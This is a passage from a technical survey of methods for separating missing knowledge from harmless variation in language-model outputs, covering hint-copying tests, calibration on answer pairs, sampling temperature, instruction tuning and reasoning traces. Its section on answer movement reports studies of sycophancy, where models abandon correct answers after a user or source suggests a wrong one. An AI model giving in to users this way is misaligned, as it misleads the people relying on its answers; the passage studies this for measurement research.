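2. For each of these tokens, build a new prompt from the completed sentence, a special token that marks the start of a new document, and the original prompt again.
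3. Run the model on each new prompt and compute the entropy of its next-token distribution.
4. Take the lowest of these entropies. If it is below a chosen threshold, classify the uncertainty as epistemic.

The table gives their illustrative probabilities, with the entropies added.

| Hint | Sweden | Norway | Europe | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Sweden | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
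| Norway | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Europe | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.09 |

The lowest entropy is 0.39, far below the original 1.05, so the test would probably classify the uncertainty as epistemic. The false hint "Norway" lowers the entropy as much as the true hint does, so the test can indicate that the model lacks a fact but not which answer is right. Given the prompt "Sweden has beautiful" and the hint "landscapes", a model should still give "lakes" and "cities" a good share of the probability.

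The document marker makes the hint resemble independent evidence, because pretraining sequences contain unrelated documents separated by these markers. Another document about Vänern would name the same country, but another document about Sweden might praise a different attraction.

Ahdritz and colleagues trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions to check that such a model can learn to copy selectively. Each question was a string of bits whose first bit gave its type, and each answer was a single bit. Questions of one type had a random answer that never changed, while questions of the other type got a new random answer each time. Without a hint, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50% for both types. When a hint suggested an answer, the model moved towards it only on questions with a fixed answer, whether or not the hint was right. This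 shows that selective copying is possible, but the first bit made the task much easier than it would be in ordinary text.

Ahdritz and colleagues scored the test on real text from Wikipedia articles, using a larger model's confidence as the label, as they had for their probes. The baseline used only the small model's original entropy.

| Small and large LLaMA models | Small model's entropy (bits) | Baseline AUROC | AUROC of the test |
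|---|---|---|---|
| 7B and 30B | 2–3 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 7B and 30B | 3–4 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 7B and 65B | 2–3 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 7B and 65B | 3–4 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 30B and 65B | 2–3 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The trained probes reached 0.93 or more for the 7B model, so the test recovers only part of the available information. But it needs labels only to set the threshold.

Some of the test's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. One prompt was the start of an article on Anastas Ngjela, cut off just after the date of birth, where the date of death seems to begin. The small model copied its hints, as it should when a date has one right value. But the larger model couldn't predict the date either, so the prompt was labelled aleatoric-like and the copying counted as a failure. Ahdritz and colleagues say the test often goes wrong this way.

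The document marker was essential. In a separate set of runs with the 7B and 30B models, the AUROC was 0.68 for the standard version, 0.62 with only an end-of-document marker, and 0.56 with no marker, the same as the baseline. The choice of hints mattered less. Using ten random tokens instead of the likeliest ones still gave 0.61, so part of the signal doesn't depend on the hint being a plausible answer.

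The test failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat the hint regardless of the prompt. On Wikipedia text, its AUROC was 0.53 or 0.54 for three models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, no better than the baseline. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect this happened because Pythia's training text marked only where documents end, but they did not establish the cause.

### When a model moves for other reasons

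The main weakness of this approach, as Pythia shows, is that a model may adopt a hint either because it lacks the answer or because it tends to copy. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a general measure of movement, the susceptibility score, as the mutual information between text added to the prompt and the model's answer. The score is zero if the added text makes no difference and equals the entropy of the answers if the text fully determines them. It measures how much the model relies on the prompt, but not whether the model has a good reason to.

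Experiments on newer models show both kinds of movement. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on multiple-choice questions. They sampled each model's choice 50 or 100 times per question and computed the entropy of those choices. They then had the model choose an answer, suggested a wrong option it had not yet seen, and asked whether it would switch. The table gives the average share of questions on which the models switched.

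| Subject | Samples all agreed | Samples varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29% | 40% |
| Medical treatment | 25% | 35% |
| Economics | 10% | 38% |
| Business | 16% | 30% |

Movement increases with uncertainty, as the In-Context Learning Test requires, but the size of the increase differs greatly between models. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched answers on 7% of the questions where its samples agreed and 77% of those where they varied. On business, Olmo 3.1 32B switched on about 5% in both cases, so its movement could not be used to measure its uncertainty.

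When a model gives the same answer in every sample but switches after being shown a different one, Guo and colleagues attribute the switch to "pure sycophancy", a tendency to give in to the user. That claim is too strong, because identical samples don't prove that the model knows the answer. The experiment also used only questions with one right answer, so it can't show whether models copy less when several answers are right, the most important comparison for separating free choice from ignorance.

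In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) also doubt that models switch answers mainly to please the user. They added false claims to questions that two GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models had answered correctly, and varied the source of the claim. Models followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having been more accurate in the past. So how far a model moves depends partly on the hint's stated source, even when the question and the hint are the same.

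How far an answer moves also depends on the model. In a mixed set of questions, half of which came with a correct suggestion, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. This does not mean that Sonnet lacked three or four times as many facts. Instructions meant to make models resist users also made them less likely to accept good information, so changing the system prompt could shift the results of a hint test too. Comparisons are safest within one model, with every hint presented in the same way. Including questions that the model reliably answers correctly would also help measure how much it copies when it has nothing to learn.

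Treating the size of the movement as an amount of missing knowledge has a further problem. By the martingale property, if a coherent predictor sees answers drawn from its own distribution, its probabilities may rise or fall after any one answer but should stay the same on average. The illustrative Vänern numbers violate this property. "Europe" started at 0.20, but its average after the three hints, weighted by their original probabilities, is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10.

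*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that real language models also violate this property. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such results rule out exact Bayesian updating, and notes that reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's predictions. But it argues that a model's predictions can stay close to those of a Bayesian learner. This closeness may be enough to rank tokens by how much they move, but it doesn't justify interpreting any single movement exactly.

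### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues train the model on two independent answers to each question. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer. It therefore learns to copy from the first answer only when copying improves the second prediction, which happens only when the first answer contains information that the model lacks. Johnson and colleagues compare this copying to a student cheating from someone else's paper. An expert has no need to cheat, so a model that benefits from cheating must lack information about the answer.

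The mathematics extends ordinary calibration to pairs. In the same notation, with [x] for the inputs that the model does not distinguish from x, a model is calibrated on pairs if

p̂(y₁, y₂ | x) = E[ p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | X) | X in [x] ]

If both answers are the same answer y, the right-hand side is the average of p(y | X)² over the group. Subtracting the square of the average p(y | X) leaves the variance of the true probability within the group:

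V(y) = p̂(y) × [ p̂(y | y shown) − p̂(y) ]

For the two biased coins, V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This is 0.4², the squared distance between the forecast of 50% and either coin's true chance of heads. For a coin known to be fair, V is 0.

A model is second-order calibrated if it reports the correct averages, variances and covariances of the true probabilities in each group. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs. If such a model reports a variance of V, then for any β between 0 and 1, its forecast is within √(V/β) of the true probability in at least a fraction 1 − β of cases. With V = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, at least 95% of the true probabilities are within 0.1 of the forecast.

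For text, the more useful quantity is a ratio:

C(y) = p̂(y) / p̂(y | y shown)

The software scores the same answer twice, once from the question alone and once as if an expert had just given it. For a model calibrated on pairs, C is between 0 and 1, and it is 1 only if p̂(y) equals the true probability. It also limits the rate of false answers, here meaning answers that the true distribution would never produce:

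share of false answers ≤ 1 − average C

The bound holds because C equals the squared average of p(y | X) divided by the average of its square. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio can't exceed the share of the group for which y is possible. A system that answers only when C is at least 0.95 will therefore give false answers at most 5% of the time, provided its model is calibrated on pairs.

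The table shows three cases with invented numbers. The first is a choice of wording, the second a choice of what to mention, and the third a fact the model lacks.

| Answer | Probability at first | Probability after the model sees it | C | Maximum share of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Paris", for the capital of France | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| "Sweden has beautiful lakes" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
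| "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |

If a model accurately predicts how people talk about Sweden, seeing one person choose "lakes" leaves its probability for that word at 5%. In the third row, the model can't distinguish Vänern from a group of lakes of which 5% are in Finland. If one expert said "Finland", every other expert would too, so the probability would rise to 1. Both lake sentences start at 5%, but their ratios differ by a factor of twenty.

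The method depends on the two answers being independent. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that duplicating a single answer to make a pair doesn't work. The second answer then always matches the first, so the model learns to copy every time. This makes p̂(y | y shown) equal to 1 and C equal to p̂(y), so both lake sentences would score 0.05. Training on ordinary web text probably encourages copying to some extent, because pages often repeat one another's wording.

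### Replies about the digits of π

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on replies to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The correct replies varied in style and content. When the digit was 6, they included "Sure, that is the number 6", "That's an even number" and "It is spelled S I X". The researchers trained a small model with 19 million parameters from scratch on pairs of such replies. Early digits appeared more often in training, so the model learned those and had to guess many later ones.

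The table shows replies about the 236th digit, an 8 that the model had learned, and the 2506th, which it had not learned. The percentages come from the log-probabilities that Johnson and colleagues report.

| Digit | Reply | Probability at first | Probability after the model sees it | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236th | "That's eight" | 5.7% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| 2506th | "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
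| 2506th | "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| 2506th | "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.09 |

"That's eight" has a probability of only 5.7% because there are many other ways of giving the same digit, and its ratio is correctly 1.0. The ratios for the unknown digit are close to what someone guessing at random should report. Half of the ten digits are even, three have names with five letters (three, seven and eight), and one is seven, so the ideal values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A vague reply gets a higher ratio than a specific one because it is more likely to be true.

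Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false replies was usually slightly below the limit of 1 − C. Johnson and colleagues also compared their filter with filters based on the reply's probability, its average probability per token, and the size of its meaning cluster. For a given number of replies, their filter let through about as many false ones as the best alternatives, or fewer.

Some ratios were above 1, which can't happen if a model is perfectly calibrated on pairs. Those slightly above 1 usually belonged to correct replies, but a few ratios were enormous. When asked for the 236th digit, the model once replied "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters", a very unlikely mistake. When the software presented this reply as an expert's answer, the model gave it an even lower probability than before, and C was about 15,000. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest accepting a reply only if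 C is close to 1, whether above or below.

The same method can reject unsafe actions. In another experiment, a model with 85 million parameters imitated experts who crossed a frozen lake and always avoided its one unsafe patch. When the model could see the patch, it took shortcuts across the ice as the experts did. When it couldn't see the patch, an expert's path would have revealed where the ice was safe, so the ratio for any path across the ice was low. The software rejected those paths and went around the lake.

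Tests on images allow a direct comparison with other estimates of ignorance. More than 50 people had labelled each picture in the test set, so the researchers knew roughly how often people chose each label. They compared each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual squared error. A harder version of the test added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The epinet in the table, from Osband and colleagues, is a small network attached to a larger one. It takes a random input that makes the predictions vary where more training data might change them.

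| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |

The eight networks' error nearly tripled on the harder task, but they disagreed no more than on the easier one. They had all failed to learn the same patterns, so their disagreement could not reveal the failure. The pairs could reveal it because they compare the model with people instead of with other models.

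### What more than two answers add

Pairs give the average and variance of the true probabilities in a group, but very different groups can have the same average and variance. Suppose a forecaster who can't tell the coins apart has either of these two collections:

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 32% always land heads, 32% always tails, 36% are fair |
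| Chance of two heads in two tosses | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Chance of three heads in three tosses | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Chance of four heads in four tosses | 0.328 | 0.343 |
| Coins that can never land heads | 0 | 32% |
| Average entropy of one toss (nats) | 0.33 | 0.25 |

C is 0.61 for heads in both collections, so the bound allows up to 39% of "heads" answers to be impossible. The true figure is 0 in collection A and 32% in collection B. Two or three tosses of each coin can't distinguish the collections, but four can, given enough coins.

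Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues introduced higher-order calibration, which requires the model to predict the mixture of true probabilities in a group. For the X-rays, the model would predict either that every scan has a 50% chance of the label "cast" or that half have a 100% chance and half have none. If the predicted mixture is correct, the average entropy within it equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over the group, with no assumptions about how the data arose. The rest of the predictive uncertainty is epistemic and reflects how much the true probabilities differ across the group.

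With k independent labels per case, a model can learn the first k moments of the mixture, which are the averages of the true probability, its square, and so on up to its kth power. Pair training is the case k = 2. The remaining error is at most proportional to 1/√k, so going from 4 labels to 16 halves the upper bound. If spread is measured by 4p(1 − p) instead of entropy, two labels per case are enough to estimate its average, which is 0.36 for both collections of coins.

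Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues use the extra labels without needing a new model. They group cases by an existing model's predictions, collect k labels for a sample of cases in each group, and record how the labels are split. On the same set of pictures, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as k rose, with a significant gain beyond k = 2. The pictures with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or very close up, which people still recognised easily. Those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

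A newer definition with a similar name is weaker. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among cases given the same predicted mixture, outcomes occur as often as the mixture's average implies. Checking this requires only one label per case. But a forecaster who reports "exactly 50%, with no doubt" for both of the oppositely biased coins would pass, since half of their combined tosses are heads. Passing therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows the true probability.

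### Where independent second answers come from

Collecting two answers is easy when people can label the same item separately, as doctors can with an X-ray, but impossible when an outcome occurs only once, such as a particular patient's response to treatment. For language models, two web pages that answer the same question may share a source, and most prompts never occur twice in the same form. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning, the later training of an existing model, and expect the method to scale to large models. Their text experiment used a tiny model and artificial replies, so it provides little evidence about how well a large assistant would be calibrated on pairs of long answers.

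A larger model could supply as many answers as needed. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues mention this option for training a small model to imitate a large one. The large model then becomes the reference, so its mistakes count as correct. Human answers have a similar limitation: if most people who answer a question repeat the same misconception, a model that has learned that misconception will gain nothing from seeing their answers, and C will be close to 1 for a false answer.

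The ratio can also fall for reasons that don't matter to the user. Johnson and colleagues note that their method may report uncertainty about parts of an answer that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose the model can't tell whether a question is about law or cooking, and that experts always answer legal questions in full sentences and cooking questions in fragments. Seeing one answer would reveal the style of the next, so C would be low even if the model knew every fact. Replacing each answer with its meaning cluster before training would avoid this, but would bring back the problems of clustering. Using more than two answers is even harder with free text, because the data needed can grow as the number of possible answers raised to the power k.

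Yes-or-no questions are more manageable, and there pairs can be used to check a model that never trained on them. If y₁ and y₂ are two independent labels, each 0 or 1, the average of the product of the model's two errors is its squared distance from the true probability:

E[ (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) ] = (p − p̂)²

For a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads and a forecast of 0.5, the average product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A single pair is too noisy to use alone, since its product here is either 0.25 or −0.25. But over many questions, the average product measures how far the model is from the truth overall. Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct a model's own estimates of its error. The resulting intervals hold without assumptions about the true probabilities, even if the model is badly calibrated. Their illustration used a million pairs. Fewer pairs give wider intervals, and the guarantee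 covers most questions drawn at random, not any particular one.

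## How training and sampling settings change what variation shows

All these methods start from a model's probabilities or from samples of its answers, and both depend on the model's training and the sampling settings. A model's answers can all agree under one set of settings and differ under another, with no change in what the model has learned.

### Temperature and cut-offs

Suppose a model is describing a little-known novel. After "The novel was first", it gives "published" a probability of 0.60, "issued" 0.32 and "printed" 0.08, and for this user all three mean the same thing. After "It came out in", it gives 1931, 1932 and 1934 the same probabilities, in that order. The table shows how different settings affect both distributions. The last row uses nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens.

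| Setting | "published" or 1931 | "issued" or 1932 | "printed" or 1934 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 1, nucleus threshold 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.65 |

Lowering the temperature rescales the raw scores regardless of what the tokens mean, so it reduces harmless variation in the verb and variation from doubt about the year by the same amount. Semantic entropy doesn't count differences in the verb at any temperature, but its value for the year still falls from 0.87 to 0.01.

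The nucleus threshold removes 1934 altogether, so that year will never appear, however many samples are drawn. Without the threshold, fifty samples at temperature 1 would have a 98% chance of including it at least once. If the novel came out in 1934, anyone reading the samples will see a choice between two years, both wrong.

Reported probabilities may not match the samples either. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), common software such as vLLM and OpenAI's interface typically reports probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature it used to choose the tokens. With sampling at temperature 0.5, the software would report a probability of 60% for 1931, which would make up 77% of the samples. Counting samples and adding up reported probabilities would then describe different distributions.

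### Temperature 1 or a tuned temperature

At temperature 1, with no cut-off, samples follow the probabilities the model learned, so this is the natural setting for estimating them. It is also common practice. McCabe and colleagues, like Farquhar's group before them, sampled at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty and at 0.1 to get the answer they graded.

Tuning the temperature may help predict errors better. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) got their best results on TriviaQA at 0.5, a compromise because higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate. But a value that suits one model and dataset may not suit another. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that fixed values of this kind often left models overconfident about the meaning of their answers.

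Their remedy is to fit the temperature to questions with known answers. In the simplest version, the software chooses the τ that makes the reference answers most probable:

τ* = argmin over τ of the average of −ln p(reference answer | question, τ)

Lamb and colleagues tested the method on short questions with three instruction-trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It improved calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones for seven ways of turning meaning clusters into confidence scores. It also beat more flexible methods, including one that sets a separate temperature for every token. The researchers argue that the per-token method's flexibility is wasted on filler words.

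Temperature 1 is better for studying what a model has learned. A tuned temperature makes more sense for deciding how far to trust an answer, especially if training has made the model overconfident. At a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.81 and 0.19. But tuning can't separate variation in wording from lack of knowledge, because it adjusts the probabilities of the verbs and the years in the same way.

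### What a single answer conceals

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with probabilities of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". Greedy decoding writes "eggs", and nothing in the text shows how close the alternative was. A tiny rounding difference could reverse the choice. Taparia and colleagues found in their tests that uncertainty scores from random sampling predicted errors much better than scores from greedy decoding or from beam search, which keeps several partial answers in parallel.

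Joshi and colleagues conclude that deterministic inference "kills" a model's ability to express uncertainty. That is true of always choosing the top token, but not of making the computation repeatable. With a fixed random seed and a constant order of additions, software can draw fifty varied samples and later reproduce them exactly. Their distinction between kinds of stability is more useful. To measure uncertainty, the frequencies of different answers must stay the same from one batch to the next, even if the texts differ. Those frequencies can shift if a provider updates the model without announcing it or changing the model's name.

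Deterministic methods also give different estimates of how uncertain a model is. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) compared nine such methods in *Decoding Uncertainty*. The table shows results for three, using a Llama 2 chat model on TriviaQA. Contrastive decoding favours tokens that the model gives a higher probability than a weaker model does. In the last column, 100 means the scores rank the answers perfectly by quality.

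| Decoding method | Average −ln p of the answer | How well it sorts answers by quality |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8.4 | 63 |
| Beam search | 25.0 | 64 |
| Contrastive decoding | 63.0 | 16 |

Beam search tripled the scores but left them equally useful, so a cut-off chosen for greedy decoding would reject far too many beam-search answers. Contrastive decoding made the scores much less useful on this task, although it gave the best results of the nine methods on translation. Some of these differences may arise because the methods can produce different answers.

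### What instruction training narrows

Pretraining teaches a model to match the variety of its training text. The later stages that turn it into an assistant reduce this variety, as Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, show with a measure called the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the total entropy of an output of N tokens. The branching factor B is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average entropy per token, so an average of 0.69 nats gives a branching factor of 2.

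The researchers drew 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Base models, which have had only pretraining, usually had branching factors two to five times as high as the instruction-trained versions. At the start of an answer, the branching factor could be as high as 12 for a base model, compared with 1.2 for the instruction-trained version. Instruction training made more difference than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. These figures also depend on the sampling settings, a temperature of 1 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9. In the example of the novel, that threshold alone lowers the branching factor from 2.4 to 1.9.

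One experiment suggests that much of this narrowing happens without any gain in knowledge. A 70-billion-parameter base model wrote answers, and an instruction-trained model with 8 billion parameters supplied one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came near the beginning of the answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. A few words from a much smaller model probably did not fill many gaps in the larger one's knowledge. Yang and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes a model use openings such as "Sure", which steer it onto predictable paths that pretraining has already created.

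The narrowing happens during both supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, where it learns to favour the better of two responses. On story writing, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 42%, and preference training reduced it by 21%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 15% and 26%.

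Because the branching factor counts tokens, it can't show whether training narrowed the wording or the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues provide evidence about answers because they grouped responses by meaning. In more than 650 experiments, they sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1 from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many instruction-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the one that also had preference training was not.

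Their explanation is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning penalise wrong probabilities. If a model puts 70% on its most likely answers and they are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its score, and training tends to find easy improvements like this. Training that maximises a reward does not have this effect. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and these figures match how often each is right. Sampling in those proportions gives a right answer 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. Always giving the first answer is right 60% of the time, so it earns more reward. Switching to that answer alone lowers the entropy from 0.67 nats to 0, although the model has learned nothing new about the question.

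Together, these results suggest that supervised fine-tuning mostly narrows wording, while preference and reward training can narrow the answers too. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different models and tasks. Still, agreement among all the samples from an instruction-trained model is weaker evidence of knowledge than the same agreement from its base version. Anyone with access to the base model can sample both and compare them.

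### Similar answers from different models

If models from different companies narrow toward similar responses, agreement between them also becomes weaker evidence. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9. They used embeddings to measure similarity, with 1 meaning the same. Within a single model, the average similarity between responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

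These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good but different answers would be. Jiang and colleagues report that responses to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they describe this as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times the baseline, so the models are more uniform, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

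Neither study compares the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human responses to three prompts but left them out because they suspected language models had written most of them. When the researchers asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Training may have narrowed the models' responses, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

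The prompt also affects variation. Asking for startling imagery from "a poet" made the embeddings more diverse, and under the most effective prompts the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The estimated number of distinct ideas did not change significantly. Rewording a prompt can therefore change the measured variation while the model's knowledge and most of its ideas stay the same.

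### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write a long passage of reasoning, called a trace, before the answer. Two traces may calculate 17 × 24 in different ways and both reach 408. The combined entropy of the trace and the answer splits into a part for the answer and a part for the different traces that lead to it, just as the entropy of an answer splits into meaning and wording.

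If a model uses four methods equally often, the entropy of its output is at least 1.39 nats. The entropy of the final answer is 0 if all four methods lead to 408, but 0.69 nats if two lead to 408 and two to 398. Counting differences between traces would give the same result in both cases, so the software should compare final answers.

Each sample should come from a new reasoning trace. If the samples share a trace that reached the answer 398, the model will almost certainly write 398 every time, even if another trace would have reached 408.

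Even full resampling does not give reliable confidence estimates. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering. On school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of samples, so the models were underconfident. Instruction-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones. Calibration probably suffers because a model can't predict its answer before reasoning, so training could not adjust its probabilities in advance.

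*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* looks for signs of error within a single trace. The researchers ran five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics and logic puzzles, using greedy decoding. At every token, they calculated the entropy, p(1 − p) for the chosen token, and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty based on how strongly small changes to the model would affect the probability. They did this for both the next token and the eventual answer. They then summarised each trace by the average levels and slopes of these measures and how closely they followed a straight line, and trained a classifier on these summaries to predict whether the answer was right.

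The best AUROC was 0.807, and the first 300 tokens alone were enough to reach 0.801. On mathematics, the linear classifier scored at least 0.727 for every model, but on the logic puzzles its scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Wrong traces generally had higher entropy, but the epistemic estimate for the final answer was lower when the answer was wrong. The researchers interpret this as a sign that wrong answers lie closer to the training data. A system that treated a low epistemic score as a sign of knowledge would therefore tend to trust the wrong answers.

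In one of their examples, a trace shows the model choosing between two readings of a question. The question asked how much more likely one odd roll of a die is than two in a row. The model correctly calculated 50% and 25%, then considered whether "how much more" meant the difference or the ratio. It chose the ratio and answered 200%, while the expected answer was 25%. On a version with a different name and die, it chose the difference. The model had the necessary facts but was unsure what the question meant. Someone who saw only "200%" would not know that it had considered another reading.

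A steady fall in uncertainty suggests that the final answer is right but doesn't prove it. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports an experiment on 300 problems that sampled five completions after each reasoning step. At temperature 0.7, the final answer was right in 69% of the traces whose entropy fell at every step and in 47% of the others. The gap between the groups ranged from 14 to 23 percentage points at temperatures from 0.3 to 1, with no consistent trend. The evidence on how steeply uncertainty falls is less clear. The abstract of *Tracing Uncertainty* says that the fall is steeper in correct traces, but its discussion says that it is steeper in incorrect ones. The paper's detailed results mostly support the abstract.

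### Why differences between decoding strategies are not "epistemic"

Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, report that 39% to 72% of the uncertainty in four models is epistemic. They took 500 story prompts from Reddit and had each model write ten stories per prompt under each of five decoding strategies, such as temperatures of 0.7 and 1.2. For every set of ten stories, they measured the diversity of meaning, vocabulary and grammar. Their epistemic share is

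variance between strategies / (variance between strategies + variance within strategies)

The first variance measures how much average diversity differs between strategies. The second, which the paper calls aleatoric, measures how much diversity differs between prompts under the same strategy.

Neither matches the usual meaning of the terms. All five strategies use the same model with the same knowledge, so the variance between them measures how strongly the output responds to a setting. More training data wouldn't necessarily reduce it, but adding a more extreme temperature could easily increase it. The variance within strategies doesn't measure free choice either. Suppose the ten stories always have a diversity of 0.2 at a low temperature and 0.6 at a high one, whatever the prompt. The variance within strategies is then zero, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic under the formula,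 even though the stories vary and none can be factually wrong.

The researchers also accurately describe their ratio as the share of uncertainty that comes from "configuration choices". "Sensitivity to decoding" would be a better name for it. This sensitivity was highest for Gemma 2B (72%) and lowest for an instruction-trained Mistral model (39%), but the figures don't show which model knows more.

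### Settings to record and hold fixed

- The exact model version and the date, and whether it is a base, instruction-trained or reasoning model.
- The full prompt, including the system prompt, any examples and the requested length or style.
- The temperature, every rule for discarding tokens, and any penalty for repetition. Providers' default values need recording too.
- Whether the reported probabilities come from before or after the temperature and the cut-offs.
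- The number of samples, the random seed if there is one, and whether each sample started in a new session.
- For reasoning models, the limit on the length of the trace, whether each sample had its own trace, and what happened to traces that ran out of space. Dropping them may remove the hardest questions.
- The serving software and hardware, if someone will need to reproduce the exact texts.

A comparison between questions or models should keep everything else the same. If a provider doesn't allow this, repeating a few of the original questions in each new batch will at least show whether the frequencies have shifted.

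## Testing whether the separation works

A score can do well on the usual trivia questions just by measuring total variation. Testing whether it separates harmless variation from lack of knowledge requires questions where the answers vary even though the model knows them.

### Four groups of questions

A suitable test set combines two properties: how many right answers a question has, and whether the model knows them.

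| Group | Example | Meanings in the samples | Score for missing knowledge should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer, known | The year *Mrs Dalloway* came out | Agree | Low |
| One right answer, unknown | The year a little-known novel came out | Usually differ | High |
| Several right answers, known | A novel by Virginia Woolf | Often differ | Low |
| Several right answers, unknown | A novel by a little-known writer | Usually differ | High |

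The most informative comparison is between the two groups with several right answers, because the samples can vary equally in both. A score that measures only variation may separate the first two groups perfectly and still do no better than chance at separating these two.

Models know different things, so testers have to label the questions separately for each model. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) count a fact as known if the model consistently answers correctly when asked directly, and as unknown if it consistently fails. They checked these labels by steering, or changing a model's internal activations to push it towards right answers. Steering should help only if the model has stored the fact. It corrected up to 22% of the errors on facts labelled known and less than 8% on those labelled unknown, so the labels are informative but imperfect.

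Rewording the question gives a more thorough check. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and decoding settings. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30. The researchers count knowledge as accessible if any version of the question produces the right answer. That is too generous for this purpose, because a model that guesses among five options has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. In their data, when rewording did correct a wrong answer, the median share of paraphrases that worked was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model.

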